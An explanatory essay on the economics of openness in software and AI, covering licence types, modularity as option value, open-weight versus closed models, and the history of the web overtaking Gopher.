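# Open software, free APIs and open-weight AI: do they speed up or destabilise frontier technology?

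## What does it mean for software or an AI model to be open?

In the loosest sense, software is open when people other than its maker can use it and build on it without negotiating for permission. Much of the internet runs on open software, and the Linux operating system is the best-known example. People now also use the word "open" for online services that any program can call, some of them free, and for trained AI models that anyone can download. Supporters of open release argue that it speeds up innovation because nobody has to wait for a contract or rebuild what already exists. Critics argue that it spreads failures, equips attackers and leaves nobody in charge of a powerful technology. The two sides are often arguing about different things, partly because "open" covers arrangements that let outsiders do very different things.

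### A small program and what it relies on

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language that people can read and edit. The computer usually runs a translated version, the executable, and someone who has only the executable can run the program but will struggle to change it. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a founding document of the free software movement, therefore defines source code as the form of a program that people prefer to work on when they make changes. This definition is hard to apply to AI.

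The raincoat program has one part that fetches the forecast and another that draws a chart of the day's rain. Each is a module, meaning a part that the programmer can change or replace without redesigning the rest, as long as it keeps to an agreed interface. Here, the interface is that the fetching part passes the chart part 24 numbers, the millimetres of rain for each hour. If a better source of forecasts becomes available, the programmer can rewrite the fetching part without changing the chart part.

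The programmer did not write the chart-drawing code from scratch. It comes from a library, a bundle of ready-made code that many programs share, and the library is now a dependency: without it the program does not work. The library probably has dependencies of its own, by people the programmer has never heard of. The forecast comes from a weather company's computers. The program sends them a postcode over the internet and gets the numbers back, following the company's published rules for such requests. Those rules are an API, or application programming interface. (A library has an API too, since the term covers any published rules by which one program calls another, but the disputes are mostly about remote services.)

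The programmer has a copy of the library, so the program will keep working even if the library's author loses interest. But the programmer has no copy of the weather service, and the cyclist will stop getting advice if the company switches it off.

### Degrees of openness

| Arrangement | Who can use it | Who can change it | Who can withdraw it | Who can see who is using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
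| Public domain | Anyone | Anyone who has the source code | Nobody | Nobody |
| Permissive licence | Anyone | Anyone, and they may keep their version closed | Nobody, for copies already out; the owner can close later versions | Nobody |
| Copyleft licence | Anyone | Anyone, but versions they distribute must carry the same rights | Nobody, for copies already out; closing later versions takes the consent of every copyright holder | Nobody |
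| Source-available licence | Anyone outside the excluded uses | The same people, within the same limits | The owner, for later versions | Mostly nobody, except where a user needs a special deal |
| Free hosted API | Anyone the provider admits | The provider | The provider, at any time | The provider |
| Paid API | Customers who accept the terms | The provider, who may sell some customisation | The provider, within the contract | The provider, usually with billing details |

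Code is in the public domain when its owner has given up all intellectual property rights in it, as CERN, the European physics laboratory, did with the first web software in 1993. The GNU Project's *Categories of Free and Nonfree Software* points out that under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, anything written down is copyrighted automatically, so an author who wants to put code in the public domain has to disclaim the copyright. An executable can also be in the public domain while its source code stays secret, in which case outsiders may legally change the program but cannot read its source.

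Most open code is still under copyright, and the owner grants rights through a licence. Permissive licences, such as the BSD licences, allow almost anything, including selling a modified version without its source code. The GNU Project warns of this using the example of the X Window System, which draws the windows on Unix computers. Its developers released it under a permissive licence, manufacturers made closed versions, and on some popular workstations only the closed versions worked. Copyleft licences prevent this. Under the most common one, the GNU General Public License, anyone who distributes the program or a modified version must pass on the source code and the same rights. This duty applies only to distribution, so a firm can modify such a program for its own internal use without sharing the source code or disclosing the change.

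Software under either kind of licence counts as free or open source software because anyone may use, study, change and pass on its source code. "Free" refers to liberty, not price. The free software and open source movements have different philosophies but accept nearly the same programs. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) sets ten criteria, including that a licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of work. The GNU Project adds that the rights must be irrevocable for anyone who keeps to the licence, and that users need not report to the developer. Enthusiasts and critics of openness both start from the fact that a developer who publishes on these terms gives up the means of knowing who uses the code and of stopping them.

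Source-available licences are meant to preserve some of this power. Engineers use Terraform to set up servers and networks by describing them in text files. Its maker, HashiCorp, published it under an open source licence for years, but in 2023 the company moved all future releases to the Business Source License. HashiCorp argued that it was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on development while other vendors sold products built on its code and contributed nothing substantial. HashiCorp's *Business Source License* still allowed everyone to read, copy and modify the code, but forbade offering it to third parties in competition with HashiCorp's paid versions.

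Firms that had built businesses on Terraform had run into hold-up, the risk that whoever controls a technology will change the terms after others have invested in it. OpenTofu, the project they founded, asked HashiCorp to reverse the licence change. When it had no reply by 25 August, it made a fork, a separately maintained copy that started from the last openly licensed code. Within a month the Linux Foundation (2023) had accepted the project, which had pledges from more than 140 organisations and a commitment of at least 18 full-time developers for five years. The fork was possible because HashiCorp could restrict future versions of Terraform but could not withdraw the old licence from code it had already released. Not every user in that position has the resources for a fork on this scale.

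Users of a hosted API have no old copy to fall back on. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists what a provider of AI services can do: monitor requests, limit their rate, block a user at any time, and change the underlying system without notice. These powers are useful against abuse, but customers have reason to fear them. A free API is free only in price, and charging for it changes little, except that a paying customer usually has a contract, while a free user often has only the provider's goodwill.

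### Access rights and control rights

All these cases involve two separate kinds of power: access rights, the freedom to use a technology and build on it, and control rights, the power to decide how it will change. The economist Kevin Boudreau distinguished them in *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (2010), a study of handheld computers. A platform's owner can give access to complementors, outside firms or people who make products that work with the platform and add to its value, while keeping full control of the platform itself. The owner can also give up control as well as granting access.

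The weather company grants access and keeps all the control. Terraform's new licence allows wide access but leaves control with one firm, while a foundation controls OpenTofu. Free software is harder to classify this way. The licence gives every user control over their own copy, but the GNU Project states explicitly that it gives no right to take part in someone else's development project. The maintainers of a popular library decide what goes into the next version, and most users just install it. The threat of a fork constrains maintainers, but how much depends on whether anyone has the staff to carry it out.

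### The same scheme applied to AI

The developer of a modern AI model can publish or withhold the training data, the training code and the model weights separately. The training code uses data, such as text and images, to adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights determine what the model does. Once training ends, the developer can offer hosted access to the model through an app or an API, and can also publish the weights so that others can run the model on their own machines.

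Three releases current in late 2026 show the range of openness. K2 Horizon is fully open. CNA reported in September, in *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, that the research institute IFM had published six models with their weights, data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) so that researchers could retrace and reproduce the work. The largest has 375 billion weights.

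Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, which means people outside the company can download its weights. Such releases usually don't include the training data or the full training code. Moonshot first offered the model through an API in October and put the weights online in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is a closed model, so Anthropic keeps the weights and everyone else uses it through an app or API.

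These labels apply to individual releases rather than companies. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, describes how OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for nine months before opening it, kept GPT-3 closed, and later released the open-weight gpt-oss. Meta went from the open-weight Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. Of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking, 51% were open in some way.

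People often call open-weight models "open source", and they are usually wrong, for two reasons. The first is that developers don't release everything the term requires. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* applies the old software test to AI by requiring the form of a model that a skilled person would want in order to change it. That means the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the data for that person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may describe data they cannot legally share, but they are expected to release the rest. Fully open models exist, but they are not the ones most people use, and hardly any prominent release comes close to meeting the definition. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found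 none that shipped the data recipe.

The other reason is the licence. Kimi's licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model under two conditions, which Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. These terms are mild, and few users will notice them. But a licence that requires some users to negotiate a separate agreement doesn't meet the free software or open source definitions, whatever else Moonshot publishes.

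The missing pieces matter little for many purposes. A firm with the weights can run the model privately and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on the firm's own examples. According to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, fine-tuning for a specialised task takes hours on one high-end chip. The missing pieces matter more to researchers, because final weights alone do not let anyone study how a model came to have its abilities. For this reason, Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, released its small Olmicro models in November 2026 with checkpoints, code and training logs.

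Anyone is allowed to use an open-weight model, but running a large one takes expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, took at least eight specialised chips costing $200,000 in total, not counting the servers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many. Most people who use large open-weight models therefore pay a hosting company for each request, and that company can monitor and block users much as a closed provider would. But a blocked user can switch to another host or buy the machines.

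Changing an open-weight model is open to anyone with the skill and the chips, and that includes training away its safeguards. Withdrawing it is close to impossible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that people can copy published weights indefinitely, and that licence terms are a weak restraint on what they do next. Their example is the reported use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. The legal footing is uncertain as well, since RedMonk notes that the law has not settled whether copyright applies to weights at all. As for seeing who uses the model, the developer can count downloads and learns almost nothing about what happens after them. (Weights also behave unlike code in other ways, which complicate any lesson from free software.)

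A closed model is the opposite in nearly every respect. Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API in June 2026, and every application that called them had to move to another model or stop working. Competitors can still copy some of what a closed model does by collecting its answers and training their own model on them, a technique known as distillation. Developers mostly object to this as a breach of their terms of service.

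### What "speed up" and "destabilise" can mean

People who say that openness speeds up technology may mean that it leads to more products. A free charting library saves thousands of programmers a month's work each, and some of them build things they would otherwise have dropped. They may also mean faster diffusion, with existing technology reaching more people sooner. Mozilla's report mentions East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, using a model small enough to run on the phone. Or they may mean that the frontier, the most capable systems at a given time, advances faster. The cassava model is strong evidence of diffusion, but it doesn't show whether openness advances the frontier.

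The capability lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, can be misread in the same way. A shrinking lag shows that abilities are spreading faster, but it doesn't show whether the best models are improving more quickly, more slowly or at the same pace as before.

"Destabilise" also has several meanings. It can refer to failures that spread. These may be accidental, as when a faulty update to a shared library breaks every program that depends on it, or deliberate, as when a supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component or service they trust. It can refer to easier misuse, where an open release helps a person do damage. The relevant measure of misuse is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. "Destabilise" can also refer to a race, in which developers who see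 rivals catching up cut safety work to ship sooner.

A release can have some of these effects without the others. The charting library leads to more products and exposes them all to the same faults, but it gives attackers few new capabilities and doesn't start a race. Olmicro may help scientists understand training, which could one day help advance frontier models, but models that small are of limited use to criminals. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training set to make misuse harder. Even if that worked, it did not reduce the pressure on competitors to release something better.

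## Why might open modules and interfaces speed up innovation, and when might they not?

The most complete theory of why openness might speed up innovation starts with modules. It is mostly about how many changes people can try, and whether they can keep the good ones without the bad. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School set it out in their book *Design Rules* (2000). In a 2023 retrospective, Baldwin traces the work to a puzzle about Sun Microsystems. Sun built fast workstations out of off-the-shelf parts and practically gave away the technology it had invented, yet it largely drove its rival Apollo out of the market. The usual explanation was that Sun's machines were "more modular", and Baldwin and Clark wanted to know how much modularity could be worth.

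They treated modularity as a source of options in the financial sense, meaning rights to do something without a duty to do it. A designer who can replace one part of a system can try a new version and go back to the old one if the new one doesn't work well.

### What splitting a system is worth

Suppose a system's makers can redesign it only as a whole. Nobody knows in advance whether a redesign will be better or worse, so we can model the change in value as a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. Half the time the new version is worse, and the makers discard it and lose only what they spent on the attempt. Otherwise they adopt it and gain 0.80σ on average. The expected gain is half of that, about 0.40σ.

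If the system is split into 25 independent modules of equal variance, each has a twenty-fifth of the total variance and therefore a fifth of the standard deviation, 0.2σ. Redesigning one module brings an expected gain of 0.40 × 0.2σ, or 0.08σ. Redesigning all 25 brings 2.0σ, five times the gain from redesigning the unsplit system. For n modules, the total is 0.40σ√n. The gain is larger because the makers can keep the thirteen or so redesigns that improved their modules and the old versions of the rest, whereas good and bad changes cancel out when the whole system is redesigned at once.

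They can also attempt a module more than once. If they make two independent attempts and keep the best of the two new versions and the old one, the expected gain rises from 0.40 to about 0.68.

| Number of modules | Expected gain, one attempt at each | Expected gain, two attempts at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsplit) | 0.40σ | 0.68σ |
| 4 | 0.80σ | 1.36σ |
| 25 | 2.0σ | 3.4σ |

Baldwin recalls a much bigger number from a thought experiment based on IBM's System/360, a family of mainframe computers from the 1960s. The modular system was worth at least 25 times as much as a comparable unsplit one. The simple version above reaches that figure by comparing 25 attempts at each of 25 modules, which gain about 9.8σ, with one attempt at the whole system, which gains 0.40σ. But this compares 25 rounds of work with one. Makers who redesigned the whole system 25 times and kept the best version would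 gain about 2σ, so for equal effort the advantage of splitting is still fivefold. The rest of the 25-fold advantage comes from experimenting more.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The factor of five depends on the modules being independent. Rodrigues and Armada (2005), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, object that the values of modules are correlated, since parts of one product tend to succeed or fail together. If nobody wants the product, a better version of any part is worth little. With perfect correlation and equal risk, they find no reason to split the system into modules unless the modules are cheaper or more valuable for some other reason. Even a correlation of 0.2 between the 25 modules shrinks the fivefold advantage to about twofold, if the overall risk of the system stays the same.

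Modules can also interact, so that a change in one forces changes in others. Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, give the example of a desktop computer, whose owner can replace the graphics card alone but usually needs a new motherboard to fit a new processor. They call the extra expense a visibility cost, because it arises when a module's workings are visible to other modules that rely on them. Suppose that replacing any of the 25 modules causes rework elsewhere costing 0.2σ, which is one module's standard deviation. Designers then adopt only the improvements big enough to cover the rework, and the total expected gain falls from 2.0σ to about 0.42σ. That is hardly better than not splitting the system, even before subtracting the cost of working out the interfaces, which Gamba and Fusari count separately and which usually rises with the number of modules.

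Some design changes may be worthless without others. Baldwin now thinks this undermines the method of valuing a design one change at a time, because people tend to plan such changes together. The method also requires that people can rank the results once they have them, which is one of the conditions in Baldwin and Clark's *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*. Ranking chatbots by tone is much harder than ranking chips by speed.

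Practitioners kept asking where to get σ, and Baldwin admits to having avoided the question for 15 years before concluding that for many technologies nobody can estimate it reliably. So the 25-fold figure is not a measurement. A result by the economist Robert Merton still stands, because it holds for any probability distribution. He showed that a portfolio of options is worth at least as much as one option on the whole portfolio. In *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues also tried the method on a small program that the computer scientist David Parnas had used to argue for one way of dividing up code, and the results supported his choice. Agreement with one expert on one small program is weak evidence, but it suggests that the method isn't absurd when applied to software.

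### What outsiders add

A modular system doesn't have to be open, since a company can build one and let nobody else work on it. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) identifies the quantities that determine a module's option value. Of these, openness most directly changes the cost of an experiment, because outsiders pay for their own attempts. The system's makers benefit from the good attempts and pay nothing for the failures.

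Baldwin's main case is IBM's System/360 mainframe line. IBM standardised the connections between the machines' parts for its own purposes, and other firms found they could attach their own disk drives and printers without IBM's permission. The connections were too simple to patent, so IBM could only sue afterwards. It mostly won, but by then the newcomers were established and customers expected open interfaces. Twelve new subindustries appeared between 1965 and 1975, and by 1980 more than 200 firms had entered the computer industry, four fifths of them making modules rather than whole systems. Baldwin concedes that the causal claim rests on one case and the order of events.

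A published interface lets outsiders build on it without asking permission, which matters most for small ideas. If a licence takes a lawyer and three months to negotiate, nobody will negotiate one for an idea worth a weekend's work, however many such ideas there are. Asking permission also means describing the idea to a firm that might take it or not see the point.

Outsiders can combine parts as well as improve them. *Modularity and Innovation* (2004) distinguishes innovation within a component from innovation by mixing and matching components. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, so ten modules with three versions each allow 59,049 systems. Nearly all of them will be pointless, and no single firm would look through them all, but people with unusual needs will each explore the few that matter to them.

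### Building on one another's inventions

In *Sequential Innovation, Patents, and Imitation* (2000), Bessen and Maskin argued that software, semiconductors and computers had been so innovative despite weak patent protection because innovation in these industries is sequential, meaning that each invention builds on the last, and complementary, meaning that different firms try different routes to the next one. In the published version, Bessen and Maskin (2009) conclude that under these conditions society, and even the inventor who gets copied, may be better off without patents. Chen, Pan and Zhang summarise the standard model of a single invention, in which stronger protection instead encourages innovation because imitators cannot reduce the inventor's profits.

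An example much simpler than their model shows how that can happen. A firm has made an invention and has a 60% chance of finding each next one, until it fails and the inventions stop. Alone, it can expect 2.5 inventions, counting the first. If a rival may copy each invention and try a different route to the next with the same odds, the chance that at least one of them succeeds rises to 84%, and the expected number of inventions rises to 6.25. The original firm gets only half the profit on each, but half of 6.25 is more than 2.5. If each firm's chance of success were below 50%, copying would leave the original firm worse off, although society would still get more inventions. Research costs, which the example ignores, also make copying less favourable to the inventor. And if the rival tried the same route, the firm would lose half its profit and nobody would gain an invention.

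The first firm could sell the rival a licence, and where licensing works smoothly, openness adds less. The argument for openness therefore depends on such deals failing for some reason, such as the firm not knowing the rival's costs and asking too high a price.

### Why anyone contributes

Modules and permission are no use unless somebody does the work. In *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2000) begin by noting that economists find it startling that programmers and companies share code they could have sold. They explain much of this sharing by career concerns. Future employers can judge a programmer's skill by reading open code, but they can learn very little about it from a closed product.

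In Eric von Hippel and Georg von Krogh's broader "private-collective" model, which Copyright Evidence's *Von Hippel and Von Krogh (2003)* summarises, contributors to a public good get private benefits that come only from helping to develop it. Giving the result away can also raise their profits by spreading a technology for which they sell related products. A simpler case is a programmer who fixes a bug because it is spoiling their own product. Keeping the fix private means reapplying it to every new version, so it is easier to send it to the maintainers.

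These motives explain why people write open software, but they don't guarantee that people will write the right amount or the right kind. Career concerns draw people towards work that others will notice.

### O'Reilly and the Apache web server

The practitioner's version of the theory is the "architecture of participation", a phrase coined in 2004 by Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books. He had noticed that licences did not explain which projects attracted contributors. Unix grew through wide collaboration although AT&T offered it under a proprietary licence, while OpenOffice, whose code was open but monolithic, never attracted much of a community. In a 2026 essay, he concludes that what matters is a small core with standard interfaces, which people can extend without asking permission.

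O'Reilly's main example is the web server, the program that sends out web pages. In 1995 Netscape and Microsoft were racing to build every feature they could think of into theirs. Apache, an open source rival, stayed small and let anyone add features without waiting for the next release. Within a few years it was by far the most popular, and O'Reilly wrote that the other two were "history". That slightly overstates the result, since Microsoft's server kept a substantial share of the market for many years. Apache was also free of charge, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from the architecture. The comparison between Unix and OpenOffice is better evidence, because OpenOffice had the more open licence but the smaller community.

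O'Reilly applies the lesson to AI, arguing that open weights matter less than people think and that the ability to swap one component for another keeps a market open. He quotes the software engineer Addy Osmani, who says almost nobody he works with tinkers with weights, but they constantly rewrite the software around the model.

### Who pays for the shared part

Suppose a thousand firms use a library that costs $100,000 a year to maintain and saves each of them $1,000 a year. Together they save $1 million a year, but no single firm has a reason to pay for the maintenance, and each can hope that another will. *Communal resources in open source software development* points out that open source software, as a public good, is exposed to this kind of free riding. Modularity does not solve the problem, because small, separate tasks are easier to take on but also easier to leave for someone else.

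The original investor has a related problem, because a modular design with published interfaces is easier to copy piece by piece than a tangled one. *The Dual Role of Modularity: Innovation and Imitation* explores this trade-off with computer simulations of modular and non-modular designs. Pil and Cohen argue that the simplicity that helps imitators also lets a firm search faster for its own improvements, so a firm that keeps improving its design may stay ahead. By 1980 the cluster of firms making computers and parts was worth more than IBM on the stock market. That was good for the industry, but a company that foresaw it might not have spent the money on System/360. The risk of discouraging investment is greatest when the first step is expensive and copying is cheap, and training a frontier AI model is extremely expensive.

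Hold-up discourages the complementors instead. If moving the raincoat program to another weather service takes 100 hours, the weather company can raise its price by up to the value of those hours and the programmer will still pay. A programmer who expects this may build less on the service, or not start. An irrevocable licence limits the danger, as the Terraform fork showed, but a free API offers no such protection. O'Reilly sees a later tightening of terms as normal, because each wave of computing begins with distributed innovation and the eventual winner gradually closes its products to protect its position.

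### When one designer does better

*Modularity and Innovation* reports that the standard advice in product design is to choose a modular structure when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance. In an integrated product, designers can share work between parts and tune them to one another, and they don't have to spend effort making parts replaceable. Drew Breunig, whom O'Reilly quotes, says something similar of AI developers who move a model's behaviour from editable instructions into the weights, describing them as "trading diversity for reliability". O'Reilly doesn't much like the trade, but he accepts that it suits many people.

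Integration has its clearest advantage when a change affects more than one module. The two parts of the raincoat program exchange hourly figures. If cyclists want figures for the next ten minutes, both parts have to change. A programmer who owns both can do that in an afternoon. If the format is a public standard that thousands of programs read, changing it takes years of committee meetings, or the old format stays.

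Openness makes interfaces even harder to change, an effect the option calculation leaves out. The owner of a closed system can find out which parts rely on an interface and change them all together, but the author of an open one doesn't know who relies on it and so can't tell how much disruption a change will cause. Improving the interface gets harder as more outsiders use it.

### When an openness requirement backfires

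*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a government rule requiring openness could do harm through prices. The model described below comes from a November 2026 version of the paper, which first circulated in October 2025.

An incumbent sells access to an AI model to a second firm, the deployer, which pays a fee for each unit of use and adapts the model into an application. In a second period, an entrant offers a comparable model at a low fee. Openness, written η, covers anything that makes a model easier to adapt, from documentation to downloadable weights. Reaching application quality Q in the first period costs the deployer cQ²/(1 + η), so more openness leads to a better application, which people use more.

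What the incumbent has published also makes the entrant's model easier to adapt, dividing the cost of adapting it by 1 + η. The deployer has learned from running the incumbent's model, but this experience helps only if the deployer stays with the incumbent. In that case, the cost is divided by 1 + kQ, where k is the strength of the learning. If fees are equal in the second period, the deployer stays if kQ is at least η.

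The incumbent therefore has three sensible strategies, which the paper calls Harvest, Defend and Dominate. When learning is weak, the incumbent harvests by opening fully and charging a high fee until the deployer leaves. When learning is stronger, it may defend by keeping the high fee but restricting openness so that the deployer stays. When learning is stronger still, it may dominate by charging a low fee and opening most of the way, because heavy use now builds the experience that will keep the deployer later.

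A full-openness mandate changes nothing under Harvest and raises welfare under Defend. Under Dominate, the mandate means the incumbent cannot keep the deployer, so it has no reason to build loyalty with a low fee. It raises the fee, and the deployer may invest less in the application even though the model is easier to adapt. If this first-period loss outweighs the second-period gain from a more adaptable rival, total welfare falls, which Xu and colleagues call the openness trap.

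The trap is quite narrow, at least for the values the paper uses in its graphs (revenue of 5 per unit of use, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5). With these values, the mandate lowers welfare only when k is above roughly 0.257, and the model allows k to be at most 0.267. In a calculation from the formulas with k at 0.26, the incumbent charges 0.5 and chooses openness of 1.41 without a mandate, and application quality is 5.4 in the first period and 13.6 in the second. The mandate raises openness to 1.5 and the fee to 2.5. Quality then falls to 3.1 in the first period but rises to 14.1 in the second, and welfare falls by about 3%. With k at 0.25, the same mandate raises welfare by about 6%.

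The result depends on several assumptions. The deployer's experience does not carry over to another model; when Xu and colleagues let some of it carry over, the trap can disappear. Publishing also has to help the entrant a good deal, and weakening that effect removes the trap in their example. The incumbent chooses between only two fees, and the upper limit on k guarantees that it loses the deployer if it is fully open. The quality of the underlying models is fixed, so the paper cannot show whether openness speeds up or slows down progress at the frontier.

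For open weights, the most doubtful assumption is that a fully open incumbent can still charge the high fee. If anyone may download and host the weights, the deployer can go to a cheaper host. Xu and colleagues have in mind firms such as Alibaba, which publishes its Qwen models and also sells access to them. A licence like Kimi's, which requires large hosting companies to make a separate deal with the developer, might preserve some of the fee. Under a permissive licence, the incumbent seems unlikely to keep much of it. Xu and colleagues' model fits a rule requiring documentation and tools for a hosted service better than one requiring the release of weights.

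### Predictions that data could test

If open interfaces speed up innovation mainly by making outside experiments cheap, new firms and products should appear soon after an interface opens, and more of them should appear where the modules are nearly independent. Access alone should produce most of this effect. Giving up control should matter mainly where firms that build complementary products fear hold-up, meaning that the platform's owner could later use its control to demand a larger share of their returns. Two useful tests are therefore PyTorch, the AI programming toolkit that Meta handed over to a foundation, and the handheld computers that Boudreau studied.

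Based on the option theory, Gamba and Fusari expect more redesign in modules that nothing else depends on, and slower change in those that set the rules for others. *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, by MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, examines the claim that modular designs adapt more easily to unplanned changes, which researchers can check against the history of real code. If O'Reilly is right, architecture should predict outside contributions better than the licence does, so a modular closed platform should attract more contributions than a monolithic open one.

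Bessen and Maskin's argument implies that stronger patents would not raise research spending in industries like software, and might lower it. The free-riding argument implies that widely used components will have too few maintainers for the number of people who rely on them. If weaker returns are a serious problem, we should expect firms to invest less in a technology's shared core after opening it, unless they earn money from something sold alongside it.

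Xu and colleagues propose testing for the openness trap by giving teams different amounts of practice with one AI model, then measuring how much work a new task takes them on that model and on a competitor's. If the practice helps almost as much with the competitor's model, the trap is unlikely.

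## How much faster did innovation go where technology was opened?

Estimates of how much openness speeds up innovation range from about 20% to fivefold, depending on what the owner opened and what the researchers counted. Two historical comparisons are also well documented, the web against Gopher and one compiler against another, but in both cases several causes acted at once. The statistical studies isolate the effect of openness better, though most count products that outsiders built on a technology, and few show whether the technology itself improved faster.

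### The web and Gopher in 1993

In 1990, someone who wanted a document from another computer on the internet usually had to know which machine and folder held it. Gopher, which a few programmers at the University of Minnesota released in 1991, replaced this with menus. The user picked a line and got a text file, another menu or a search box, without needing to know where it came from. The web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN, put links inside the documents instead. At first Gopher was far more popular. MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016) recounts that in March 1992 Berners-Lee suggested combining the two systems, but Mark McCahill, who led the Gopher team, looked at the web and turned him down.

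In early 1993 the university said it wanted money from commercial users. MinnPost dates the announcement to a Gopher conference that year, but users were already arguing about it on 25 February, in JQ Johnson's newsgroup thread *gopher licensing* (1993). McCahill explained there that the fee was for commercial use of the university's own code. Other universities could keep using the code to run their campus information systems, and Minnesota made no claim on Gopher software that others had written independently. The protocol, the rules by which Gopher programs communicated, stayed free for anyone to use. So Gopher was never closed, and a company that disliked the fee could write its own server. John Franks, a mathematician at Northwestern University, thought a minimal one would not cost much.

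Many users were alarmed all the same. Edward Vielmetti, who worked for an internet company in Michigan, wondered whether he would have to buy back code he had contributed himself. He thought the only sane basis for a commercial service was an entirely new server. A contractor at NASA, which is neither a business nor a university, wanted to see a legal document before his group put more time into Gopher. None existed, and one of the Gopher programmers admitted that lawyers hadn't really looked at the matter. This fear of hold-up came less from the fee than from not knowing what the university might do next. In September a magazine was still telling readers that they would owe Minnesota a fee for building their own Gopher server, a claim McCahill (1993) corrected in *article in september 20th issue of INFOWORLD*.

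CERN, by contrast, gave up all its rights in the basic web browser, the basic server and the library of code they shared on 30 April 1993, as Smith and Flückiger describe in *Licensing the Web*. Gray's *Web Growth Summary* (1996) records the web's growth after that. Its traffic shares are for NSFNET, then the main backbone of the American internet.

| Date | Gopher's share of traffic | The web's share of traffic | Web sites |
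|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 130 |
| December 1993 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 623 |
| June 1994 | 3.7% | 6.1% | 2,738 |
| December 1994 | 3.6% | 16.0% | 10,022 |

Gopher kept growing after news of the fee, though people often treat the web's easy win as a lesson in licensing. Berners-Lee, who was not a neutral witness, called the fee "an act of treason" and wrote that industry dropped Gopher "like a hot potato", in a memoir passage quoted in *gopher*, an entry in the online computing dictionary FOLDOC. The traffic figures don't show such a drop in 1993, and Gopher's share more than doubled in the year from June. Lee's *Where Have all the Gophers Gone* gives a count of 6,958 Gopher servers in April 1994, over a year after the news. *WWW packet count info and history* (Sanders, 1994) plotted monthly traffic for both systems. Gopher's was still growing roughly linearly, while the web's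 doubled about every four months and passed Gopher's in the spring of 1994.

These counts have flaws. Lee points out that a web page with pictures takes many more transfers than a Gopher menu, so traffic figures exaggerate the web's popularity. But Berners-Lee (1993), in *Latest NSFnet trends*, noted that some Gopher traffic came from people using web browsers, which could also open Gopher menus. Wiggins (1993), in *PS chart*, warned that the backbone figures left out Europe and missed servers that ran on non-standard ports. The web certainly overtook Gopher, but it may therefore have done so some months earlier or later than the table suggests.

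The main rival explanation for Gopher's decline is Mosaic, a web browser from a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. It showed pictures within the text and had a back button. According to W3C's *A Little History of the World Wide Web*, its first test version came out in February 1993, the same month as the news about Gopher's fee, and working versions for Windows and Macintosh followed in September. The Gopher team had kept to text because pictures took so long to load, but modems then got faster, and by 1994 the lack of pictures put Gopher at a disadvantage. Minnesota Computing History's *Gopher Protocol* gives the fee and faster modems as the two major reasons for the decline.

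If CERN's April 1993 declaration had been decisive, the number of web servers should have started growing faster that spring, but the counts don't show a jump. W3C's history lists 26 reasonably reliable servers in early November 1992 and about 50 in January, so the number was already doubling roughly every 2.5 months. It doubled about every 3.5 months between January and Gray's count of 130 in June, and about every 2.7 months in the second half of the year. The counts come from different sources and the early ones are small, so they could hide a modest effect. The later acceleration fits the release of Mosaic for ordinary computers at least as well as it fits the declaration.

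The fee also applied to commercial users, and very few early web sites were commercial. Gray found that 1.5% of sites had a .com address in June 1993 (about two sites) and 4.6% in December (about 29). The share was still only 13.5% in June 1994, when the web had already overtaken Gopher in traffic. Companies trying to avoid the fee can't have produced much of the web's early growth, because most of it came from organisations that didn't have to pay.

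The fee may still have hurt Gopher indirectly, by discouraging the people who improved the software. Lee argues that Gopher's design didn't doom it, since many of Mosaic's features soon appeared in Gopher programs too. But Gopher had too few developers to keep up. Its core team never had more than six members, who also had to answer the university's computer helpline. The team had kept most decisions to itself, and the licensing dispute put off outsiders who might have helped. Mosaic probably drew users to the web, and the fee probably made developers less willing to fix Gopher's shortcomings. No one knows how much each contributed to Gopher's decline.

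Gopher's openness may have hurt it too. The Computer History Museum observes that the web absorbed potential rivals by adding support for them. Because the Gopher protocol was public, Mosaic's makers could let people read Gopher menus in a web browser, so users could switch to the web without losing access to Gopher. This helped users but not the university, which had paid for Gopher and introduced the fee to try to cover its costs. McCahill asked in the newsgroup whether a publicly funded body might pay for the work instead, which could have allowed a GNU-style licence. The university eventually released its Gopher software under the GNU General Public License when hardly anyone was using it (in September 2000, according to Wikipedia's *Gopher (protocol)*).

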